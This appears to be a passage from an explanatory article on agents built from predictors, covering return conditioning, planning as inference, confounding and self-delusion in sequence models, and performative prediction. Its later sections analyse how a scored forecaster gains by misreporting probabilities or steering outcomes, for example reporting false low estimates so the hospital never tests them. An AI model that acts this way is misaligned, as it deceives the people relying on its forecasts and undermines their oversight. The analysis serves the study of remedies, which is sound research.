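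Their experiments therefore used three games that involve chance: the gambling example, Connect Four against an opponent who fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the highest possible. Conservative Q-learning makes deliberately cautious estimates of each action's value, and ESPER is their own method.

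| Game | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful because the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2, but ESPER does better than either value. In 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned model, because its weakness came from conditioning on return rather than from a lack of data.

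ESPER conditions only on what the agent controls. It sorts the recorded runs into groups and penalises any grouping that would help a second model predict how the environment responds, so the group labels can't carry information about luck. It then replaces each run's actual return with the average for its group. In the gambling example, every run that took the bad gamble gets the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and an agent conditioned on a return of 1 now chooses only the certain reward. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that training can be sensitive to settings and that the groups can vary from one training run to the next.

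In the invented hospital, the groups would be the four actions, with average success rates of 0.05, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.99. A manager who asked for 0.99 would get patients struck off every time, whereas plain conditioning struck them off one time in 200. A manager who asked for 0.60 would get re-triage. Removing luck makes the agent better at delivering the requested result, so the choice of request matters more.

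Researchers have continued to study when this method works and how it might be fixed, in papers such as *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) and *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

### Which kind of inference planning is

Another remedy changes the inference instead of the records. Exponential weighting revises the scaffold's forecast of events as well as its forecast of the action, but the agent can't choose whether an emergency arrives. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that inference gives exactly the right answer in a deterministic world. In a random world it needs an approximation, which keeps the predictor's original forecast of events and revises only the actions. The weight of an action then becomes exp(average reward)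 instead of the average of exp(reward). The tight surgery schedule gets a weight of e^0.75 = 2.12 and the cautious one gets e^1 = 2.72, so the scaffold picks the tight schedule 44% of the time instead of 68%.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several calculations that go by the name "planning as inference". Attias (2003) looked for the single most probable combination of actions and events. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) made the policy part of the model and adjusted it to make success as likely as possible, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues consider learning more than inference. Others looked for the best fixed plan or, like Sergey Levine, added up the weights of all courses of events.

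The invented backlog example from earlier shows how these differ. The backlog has two equally likely causes, and checking the room log reveals which one it is.

| What the calculation finds | Value |
|---|---|
| The single most probable successful course of events | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| The success of the best fixed plan | 0.45 |
| The success of the best plan that reacts to the log | 0.80 |
| The sum over both remedies | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |

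Only the third row gives the value a planner needs. The value for the best fixed plan is too low because the plan doesn't use the log, and the sum isn't the success rate of any policy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proved that the values always come in this order. In a deterministic world the first three are equal, which helps to explain why the confusion lasted. They also showed that the calculations all maximise the same expression except for its *entropy* terms, which measure how spread out the probabilities are. Planning needs its own entropy terms, and with them inference gives the same answer as value iteration, a standard exact method for finding the best policy.

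They tested an approximate version on 5,000 small artificial problems. When events were very random, it chose better actions than the other kinds of inference, even when those were computed exactly. When events were nearly predictable, exact calculations of the best course of events or the best fixed plan did better. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, their method clearly outperformed a leading fixed-plan method in the two sets with substantial randomness and was competitive in the others. In another test, the agent could make its environment more predictable by accepting a lower reward. The fixed-plan method did so and earned 0.33, while theirs remained able to react to events and earned 1.

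This correct form of planning still uses λ. Any λ above zero makes the planner favour risk, and it maximises average reward only as λ approaches zero. At λ = 1 it would always choose the tight surgery schedule. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites the correction as an added penalty, equal to the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known. This penalty favours committing to one action, so the planner no longer samples. In the one-step hospital example, it would strike patients off. The correction therefore returns planning as inference to maximisation, whereas the original method mostly stayed close to ordinary behaviour.

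### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, which uses a goal distribution g over observations, belongs to the same line of work. Lionel Levine translates g into a utility function by scoring each observation x by log g(x) and adding up the scores. Any bounded utility over observations can be written this way. Suppose the invented scheduler's g assigns probability 0.9 to a report showing a fall in recorded waits and 0.1 to a report showing no fall. The expected surprise, −log g, is 2.19 for doing nothing and 0.13 for striking patients off. An agent that only minimised expected surprise would strike them off, as would an agent that maximised success.

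Active inference adds a reward for gaining information. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, split the cost of a plan, its *expected free energy*, into three parts:

- Risk is the divergence between the states that the agent expects and the states that it prefers.
- Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state.
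- Novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works, and it lowers the cost.

They show that ordinary approximate inference, with suitable added terms, produces this cost. Each plan's probability is then its base probability times exp(−cost), with a further penalty in the exponent for changing beliefs. This has the same form as conditioning on success, except that the score also counts what the agent would learn.

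Defining goals as observations doesn't remove the problem of luck, which Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues call optimistic inference in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026). They argue that an active-inference planner needs two separate additions to ordinary inference: the 2024 planning correction, which makes it choose a policy it can carry out, and the terms that make it seek information. In three grid worlds, the full combination did better than versions that lacked either addition.

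*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a maze to distinguish seeking information from being able to use it. One of two locations is the goal, and the agent doesn't know which. It earns 1 for finishing at the goal and loses 1 for finishing at the other location, provided it has kept a control knob at the highest setting. Turning the knob down makes it likely to fall into a safe area worth 0.33. Guessing earns zero on average, so an uninformed agent should settle for the safe area. A cue reveals the goal, but visiting it takes a step and then drops the agent at a random location. To benefit, the agent has to seek the cue and plan different moves for each place it might land.

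Planners with no term for information didn't look for the cue. A planner that valued information but fixed its later actions in advance couldn't use the cue reliably. The two methods that valued information and could adapt their later actions solved the maze. One explored a tree of possible futures, and the other used inference that let later actions depend on later states. The maze has only seven locations and five knob settings, so the result is evidence about what each method can represent, not about how well either would work on a problem the size of a hospital.

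## When an action is read as evidence

In the hospital scheduler example, we have so far assumed that P(G | a), the success rate when people chose action a, equals P(G | do(a)), the success rate if the agent takes it. In real records the two often differ, because people choose actions for reasons that can also affect the result.

### A drug that seems to do harm

In another invented case, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors can see how ill each patient is, but they don't write it down. They give a drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

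| Patients (invented example) | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 450 | 225 | 0.50 |
| Severe, no drug | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Mild, drug | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Mild, no drug | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |

The drug helps both groups. But a predictor given only treatments and outcomes estimates a recovery rate of 0.54 for treated patients (270 of 500) and 0.74 for untreated ones (370 of 500). Both rates are correct, and the treated rate is lower because most treated patients were severely ill to begin with. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and severity is a *confounder* because it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

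With s for severity, the two calculations are:

- Conditioning: P(recovery | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) P(recovery | s, a)
- Intervening: P(recovery | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(recovery | s, a)

They differ only in how they weight the two groups. Of the patients the doctors treated, 90% are severely ill. If an agent treats everybody, only half are severely ill, because its decision doesn't change how ill they are. Intervening therefore gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 without it.

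A scaffold that maximises the conditional probability of recovery withholds the drug from everyone. The predicted recovery rate is 74%, but only 50% of patients recover, compared with 64% under the doctors. Sampling actions conditioned on recovery doesn't solve the problem. It gives the drug a probability of 270/640, or about 42%, and if patients are treated at that rate without regard to severity, 58% recover. That is slightly worse than the 60% who would recover if half were treated at random, without conditioning on recovery.

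New records would correct the scaffold, but slowly. It would have to withhold the drug from 2,500 more patients before the pooled recovery rate without the drug fell to 0.54. About 500 of those patients would not recover, though they would have with the drug.

### Self-delusion in sequence models

An agent can make the same mistake with its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) considers a sequence model trained to predict the next item in records of an expert's actions and the observations that followed. To imitate the expert, a scaffold samples an action from the model's predictions, carries it out, adds it to the context and repeats.

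The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows which box has the prize, θ, always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

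Now the model samples an action itself and gets box 1. The expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there, so Bayes' rule gives P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is one half. It would have made the same prediction after sampling box 2.

The expert's choice is evidence about θ because θ influenced it. Nothing about θ influenced the model's choice, so the calculation has to treat that choice as an intervention, which gives P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). After an action a and an observation o, the two updates are:

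- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Treating the action as an intervention drops the factor P(a | θ), so the agent learns from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it acted. Whether this is correct depends on the causal order, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone. For example, if a stagehand waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there.

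The mistake compounds over many steps. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a row of five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. That failure divides the odds of lever 3 being the best, relative to any other lever, by three. But the model also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six. Its probability that lever 3 is the best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the failure. If it treated the pull as an intervention, the probability would fall to 0.08.

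In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the conditioning model settled on the best lever once and on a wrong one twice, while the intervening model found the best lever every time. Three runs prove little, but the pattern makes sense because the conditioning model doubles a lever's odds each time it pulls it, even if the lever never pays out.

For a language model, its own words are actions and the user's words are observations. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the name, so the model treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and keeps writing as though he were. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when the observations contain enough information about the hidden facts.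 They also warn that adding a model's output to its training data and retraining it will only confirm its delusions.

### Counterfactual teaching

Their remedy is a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take, then samples its own action, which the scaffold carries out. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The model's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action the model took. The model learns to predict observations in the usual way, by comparing its predictions with what happened.

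During this training the model chooses actions without knowing θ, so the best prediction does not treat its past actions as evidence about θ beyond what its observations already provide. With enough training and a flexible enough model, the model's predictions approximate P(next action | do(past actions), past observations). Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method in which an agent draws a hypothesis according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

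The method needs an expert available throughout training. With only recordings, it fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because θ may be different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem, which they leave unsolved.

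A model that converses also has to learn which words are its own. A sequence of three binary symbols has eight possible histories, but 64 if each symbol could have come from either the model or someone else. The model needs suitable training for all 64.

### What happens in trained models

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the lever game over 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each setting. An imitator trained only on recordings matched the expert at some noise levels. At others it kept repeating its first random choice and was right one time in five. A slight change in the noise could switch it from one result to the other. An imitator trained on the consequences of its own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. Swamy and colleagues proved that this kind of training works in general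 if the learner can identify the hidden fact over time and recover from early mistakes. On several simulated control tasks, the imitators trained on recordings did worse when they had access to their own history.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related problem with a common example from driving. An imitator sees both the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up during braking. The human driver brakes because of a hazard, but the imitator learns to brake whenever the lamp is already on.

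Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion directly in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model played a game in which it tried to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same and five were random, and the experts in the training data knew all 15. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches, so it predicted that the lock would open after it set them itself. The divergence between its forecast and the correct one was 1.39, the same as for a forecast that gives 100% probability to an event whose true probability is 25%. Retraining the model on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, reduced the divergence to 0.18. The model's rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mostly corrected its forecasts. This remedy needs no expert, but it needs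 real outcomes, and the padlock experiment is much simpler than the setting of a full-sized language model.

The closest evidence from large models comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on keeping a running total. At each step, the models looked up a number in a list supplied with the question and added it to the total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Using a larger model did not reduce this effect, but models that reasoned step by step before answering did not show it.

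Ortega's account could explain this result, since errors in a text are evidence of a careless writer, who will probably make more. But Sinha and colleagues didn't test for hidden causes, and a model might also repeat errors simply because it copies patterns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the context can cause models to make mistakes even on problems where they start out confident. GPT-4.1's accuracy on each problem with two wrong answers in the context barely correlated with its accuracy without them (0.13). The correlation for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.52, so it seems to have kept more of its initial strengths.

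Artificial errors are a poor substitute for a model's own errors in training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them. The researchers attribute this to differences between the inserted errors and those that models really make, which fits the success of training on a model's own actions.

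### When the two quantities agree

Randomising an action removes its link with whatever else affects the result. If the doctors had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, half the patients in each group would have been severe cases, and conditioning would have given the correct 0.70 and 0.50.

The quantities also agree if the predictor's input includes every fact that influenced both the choice and the result. Among severe patients, the recovery rate with the drug is 0.50 whether a doctor or a scaffold selects it. In the box example, a model can condition on its own choice without error if its input includes the prize's location.

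Seeing most of the relevant facts may not be enough. Suppose the records include a severity score that matches the patient's true severity 80% of the time, regardless of treatment. Adjusting for the score gives 0.57 with the drug and 0.70 without it, so the scaffold would still withhold it. At 90% accuracy the figures are 0.60 and 0.65. The comparison favours the drug only once the score is right about 93% of the time.

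*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists two further remedies for hidden common causes. One is to make explicit assumptions about them. The other is to use an *instrument*, something that affects the treatment and affects the result only through the treatment, such as a random supply shortage. The paper describes hidden confounding as a central limitation in complex biological systems.

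### Evidential and causal decisions

Philosophers disagree about which of the two probabilities a rational agent should use. Evidential decision theory scores an action by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that the agent performs it, so it uses the conditional probability. Causal decision theory scores an action by what it would bring about, so it uses the probability under intervention. Someone who applied evidential theory directly to the hospital's records would withhold the drug, because 0.74 is greater than 0.54, while someone who applied causal theory would give it, because 0.70 is greater than 0.50.

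Evidentialists reply that an agent should condition on everything it knows, including its own reasons, rather than take the probability from the records. If a scaffold chooses without seeing the patient, severity plays no part in its choice. Once the calculation includes that fact, the choice is no evidence about severity, so the probability of a severe case stays at 0.5 and conditioning gives 0.70 and 0.50 after all. The agent's reasons *screen off* the correlation between treatment and severity. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after examples in which the hidden cause of an action also produces an urge that the agent can notice.

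If the defence works, both theories recommend the drug. But it requires the context to state how the scaffold selects its actions, and the predictor to infer what follows from that. A predictor trained only on doctors' decisions may return 0.54 and 0.74 regardless of the context. The defence also assumes that the agent knows its reasons. A neural network that imitates doctors may respond to signs of severity that nobody has identified, in which case its choice is evidence about the patient.

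For agents that act repeatedly, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes an evidential value based on the action from one based on the whole policy. In the drug example, a doctor's decision to treat this patient suggests that the patient's condition is severe. Because a policy of treating everybody is no evidence about this patient, conditioning on the policy gives 0.70.

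Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when an action remains correlated with an outcome even after the agent fully knows their own reasons for acting. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable forecaster has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. Evidentialists usually take only the closed box, because players who do so tend to find the million. Causal theorists take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

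Causal theory has a practical difficulty of its own, since the agent has to know what causes what. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) extends it to agents that are unsure, by having them assign probabilities to a family of causal models. In the drug example, a rival model holds that severity plays no role and the drug simply lowers recovery from 0.74 to 0.54. If the agent gives the confounding model probability c, the expected recovery rates are:

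- With the drug: 0.70c + 0.54(1 − c)
- Without the drug: 0.50c + 0.74(1 − c)

The agent should give the drug only if c is above one half. More records of the same kind can't change c, because both models fit them equally well.

### What the Scientist AI predictor has to learn

Bengio and colleagues adopt the interventional reading. Releasing an answer is an action, so they require their predictor to answer correctly when the context contains a do-statement about one of its own released answers. Adding such a statement may change the probabilities of later events but never those of earlier ones. The deluded sequence model lacked this property, since its choice of box changed the probabilities it assigned to where the prize already was.

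As worded, the requirement covers only the predictor's answers. If a scaffold prescribes drugs or edits waiting lists, the requirement needs to cover those actions too. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) adds that an intervention in a model predicts the effects of a real action only if someone has specified how the two correspond. For example, ordering a drug doesn't guarantee that the patient takes it.

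Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the notation by training on do-statements generated from parts of sampled causal models. They would also add data from simple situations created so that a prediction affects its own outcome. This may not be enough. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a language model given interventional evidence learned the direction of causal effects, getting 41 of 50 test cases right. When observational records competed with that evidence, the model got 18 right and reversed 19, and adding more interventional evidence didn't help. Removing the observational records from the context restored much of the ability. A predictor could therefore learn to answer do-questions and still rely on correlations when a scaffold supplies it with ordinary hospital records.

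The training data must also contain enough information to answer the causal question. Bengio and colleagues require the dataset, as it grows, to reveal as much about the true causal model as all the observable variables could. A dataset can meet this requirement and still leave c at its prior value if nobody ever records severity or randomises the drug. With c at one half, an honest predictor gives recovery a probability of 0.62 with or without the drug.

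Averaging over causal models in this way is the standard Bayesian answer, and *Use What You Know* (2026) describes how to train a network to approximate it. But the average depends on which models are included. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which would exclude the correct model in this case. If the correct model is included, a randomised trial of just 50 patients, half of them on the drug, would typically multiply its odds by about 100.

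Some actions are too dangerous to randomise. Suppose the hospital's administrators strike patients off the list only after confirming by phone that they have been treated elsewhere, and the calls aren't in the records. P(H | strike off) might then be 0.002, although P(H | do(strike off)) is still 0.90. A harm check that used the conditional figure would approve the action. Bengio and colleagues rightly define their harm check with interventions, but the predictor can't learn the interventional probability from the administrators' decisions. They also assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so the predictor could learn from other cases in which sick people went without care. Clerical errors that removed patients from the list would be especially useful, because they didn't depend on whether the patients still needed treatment.

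## When the prediction changes the outcome

When people act on a published forecast, they can change whether it comes true. If a hospital forecasts a crowded emergency department and some patients stay home, the department may be quieter than forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes releasing a prediction as an intervention, because the prediction becomes a cause of the outcome.

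A forecast can also make itself come true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who argued that the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options became accurate partly because it shaped how traders behaved.

### Answers that stay true after release

Perdomo and colleagues formalised *performative prediction* in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's settings, θ, have no effect on the data it will meet. Perdomo and colleagues let the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. With ℓ for the error on a data point Z, there are then two standards for a good model:

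- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), so it can lower its error by changing the data.
- A *performatively stable* model θ_S fits the data that its use has produced at least as well as any other model would. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ_S), which stays fixed during the comparison.

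For a single probability, stability amounts to a consistency condition, which Bengio and colleagues adopt for their scaffold:

q = Q(y | x, do(the released answer is q)).

To be consistent, the released answer q has to equal f(q), the predictor's estimate of what will happen once q is released. A value for which f(q) = q is called a *fixed point* of f.

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the published figure is below 0.3, savers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If the figure is 0.3 or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.9. Only two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.9, match the probability that results from publishing them.

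Now suppose a city publishes the probability of congestion on its main road. If the published figure is below 0.5, drivers take the main road as usual, and the probability of congestion is 0.9. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, enough drivers take another route to reduce the probability to 0.1. No published figure can match the resulting probability, even if the predictor models drivers' responses perfectly.

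No consistent answer exists here because of the sudden switch at 0.5. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a consistent answer always exists if f is continuous. If drivers responded gradually, with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, announcing 0.5 would be correct because f(0.5) = 0.5.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a person, Bob, who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. A machine predicts his choices with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the predictions. Once he sees them, either the machine predicts wrongly or he fails to do the opposite.

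### Accuracy leaves the choice open

The bank has the opposite problem, because either of two forecasts would prove correct. If the newspaper announces 0.9 and the bank collapses, its forecasting record looks excellent. It would look just as good if the newspaper had announced 0.05 and the bank had survived. Savers can therefore lose their money because of a correct forecast, and comparing that forecast with the outcome won't show that a better one was available.

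*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a more general version. A predictor can satisfy a very demanding form of calibration that accounts for its own influence and still have the highest possible average error on the outcomes it helps to produce. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that those outcomes are easy to predict or that they are good.

A predictor with enough consistent answers to choose from could steer events toward any outcome. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The probability of going up equals the announced probability, as long as the announcement is between 0.25 and 0.75, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor that announced 0.75 whenever the number was below 100 and 0.25 whenever it was above would remain perfectly calibrated while moving the number from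 0 to 100 in about 200 steps on average and then keeping it nearby.

### Scoring a forecaster on what happens

The way people reward a forecaster partly determines whether it gives a consistent answer, and which one it chooses if there are several. A *scoring rule* rewards a forecast according to the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score only by reporting p. One example is the Brier penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

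When a forecast can affect the outcome, a forecaster can improve its score either by describing the world more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores the second possibility in a story about a forecasting machine.

In the invented bank, an honest forecast of 0.05 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and an honest forecast of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.09. A forecaster trained to minimise the penalty would keep savers calm, but only because of the probabilities chosen for this example. If the probabilities were 0.2 with calm savers and 0.95 with panicked ones, the penalties would be 0.16 and 0.0475, and the same forecaster would cause the panic.

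The predictor may also score better by misreporting the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank whose savers respond gradually to the forecast, with f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9). The three consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for these and two other announcements.

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected penalty |
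|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement is false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest answer would.

### How far honest reporting fails

Calculus shows how large the lie will be. The expected Brier penalty for announcing q is f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q². Setting its derivative to zero gives

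q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½).

The left-hand side is the error in the announcement. It equals the forecaster's influence, f′(q), times the distance between the announcement and one half. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or announces exactly 0.5.

For example, suppose a pharmacy association forecasts a medicine shortage, and people stock up in response, so that each ten percentage points added to the announced probability raise the actual probability by two. If the consistent answer is 0.70, the association does best by announcing 0.77, which makes the actual probability 0.71. If the increase were four points instead of two, with the same consistent answer, the association would do best by announcing that a shortage was certain, and the actual probability would be 0.82.

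Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule avoids the problem entirely. For every strictly proper rule, and every consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that answer is the only consistent one but the forecaster scores better by announcing something else. This happens even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the medicine example. If f is random with a reasonably smooth distribution, the best announcement is almost never consistent, leaving aside announcements of complete certainty.

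For questions with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. When there are several consistent answers, these rules also make the forecaster always prefer the highest or always the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the minimum error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

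They also simulated questions with five outcomes, using the Brier score and randomly generated linear responses to the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the best announcement and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. Real responses to forecasts may be much weaker or stronger than these, so the result mainly shows that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

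This incentive arises only if someone scores the forecaster on events that its answers could have affected. Language models usually learn by minimising a loss equivalent to a strictly proper scoring rule, but when they train on a fixed collection of text, their answers can't change that text. The problem appears if engineers score a model on what happens after it answers, or keep whichever version later has the best record, both of which consequence-invariant training forbids.

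Removing the incentive doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a response to discussion of Demski's parable, argues that a predictor could produce such forecasts without a detailed model of itself. A general belief that very good predictors exist and that their forecasts come true might be enough.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore look at training methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast to fit it. The forecaster announces a probability, observes how likely the event then becomes, announces that figure next time and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this settles on a forecast that matches the probability it produces, without favouring the most predictable outcome. But the starting point determines which forecast it reaches. In their bank example, a first announcement of 0.59 eventually leads to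 0.1 and one of 0.61 leads to 0.9, so a difference of two percentage points at the start determines whether the bank probably survives.

### When only the chosen action is scored

In an agent built from a predictor, the forecasts influence which action is taken. The scaffold queries the predictor for each action's probability of success and chooses one action, so the outcomes of the others are never observed.

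Suppose the invented hospital has blocked the option of striking patients off, and it pays an outside forecaster to estimate the chance of success for each of the other three options. It takes the action with the highest estimate and applies the Brier penalty only to that estimate. The honest estimates are 0.05 for doing nothing, 0.40 for the extra clinic and 0.60 for re-triage. If the forecaster reports these, the hospital re-triages and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0.01 for both the clinic and re-triage, the hospital does nothing and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475. Waiting times stay high, as forecast, and the hospital doesn't discover that the other two estimates were false because it never tries those actions.

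The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations could use *decision markets* to choose between actions. Traders bet on the result of each action, and the organisation cancels the bets on actions it doesn't take. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that these markets don't give traders the same incentive to be honest as ordinary prediction markets do.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If this trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast needed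 no correction. If the trader is honest about solar but claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, the worse investment by the trader's estimate, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### What the remedies cost

Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper system of this kind must give every action some chance of being chosen, however bad the forecasts for it are. One such system draws the action at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action drawn. If an action with a probability of 0.01 is drawn, the score is multiplied by 100. On average, the forecaster's total is the same as if the hospital had tried every action and scored every forecast, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the choice.

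This has the same drawback as random exploration, since the hospital has to carry out whatever it draws. Striking patients off with a probability of 0.01 would add 0.009 to the probability of serious harm at each decision. Reducing the probability to one in a million would nearly eliminate this risk, but the score would then depend on very rare events, each weighted by a million. The hospital could leave the dangerous action out of the draw, but then the forecaster would have no reason to be honest about that action. Randomisation therefore works best for actions the hospital would be willing to try anyway.

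Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert only for a recommendation. The decision maker rewards the expert based on how well things turn out, so both prefer the same action and nobody has to act at random. Othman and Sandholm, and later Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), similarly found that the scoring rule has to match the decision maker's goals in some sense. Such a reward is reasonable for a human consultant whose client wants the right thing. In the hospital, a forecaster rewarded for lower recorded waits would recommend removing patients from the waiting list. It would also have a stake in the outcome, which the separation between predictor and scaffold was supposed to prevent.

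Competition between forecasters is another possible remedy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on performative prediction, includes a paper on joint scoring rules, which reward each forecaster for doing better than a rival. If two forecasters both know that doing nothing succeeds 5% of the time, neither can beat the other by steering the hospital towards doing nothing. But this depends on the rivals having similar information. The trader in the solar example was also paid for doing better than somebody else, and lied because the market had a worse estimate of solar's chances. Two copies of the same model would have similar information, but they might also make the same mistakes or learn to cooperate.

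A *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017, predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The operators hide a small random share of the answers and score the oracle only on those. A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. However, an answer may become false once somebody reads it. In the congestion example, drivers who hear no forecast take the main road, so the oracle correctly answers 0.9. When the city publishes that figure, drivers go another way, and the probability of congestion drops to 0.1.

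That may be acceptable for a warning, since the city wants to know what would happen if nobody responded. It is less useful for choosing an action. If the oracle predicts the hospital's waiting times assuming the scheduler never reads the answer, its prediction doesn't directly show what would happen if the scheduler followed it. The operators also have to actually hide some answers, including some that would have prevented an accident.

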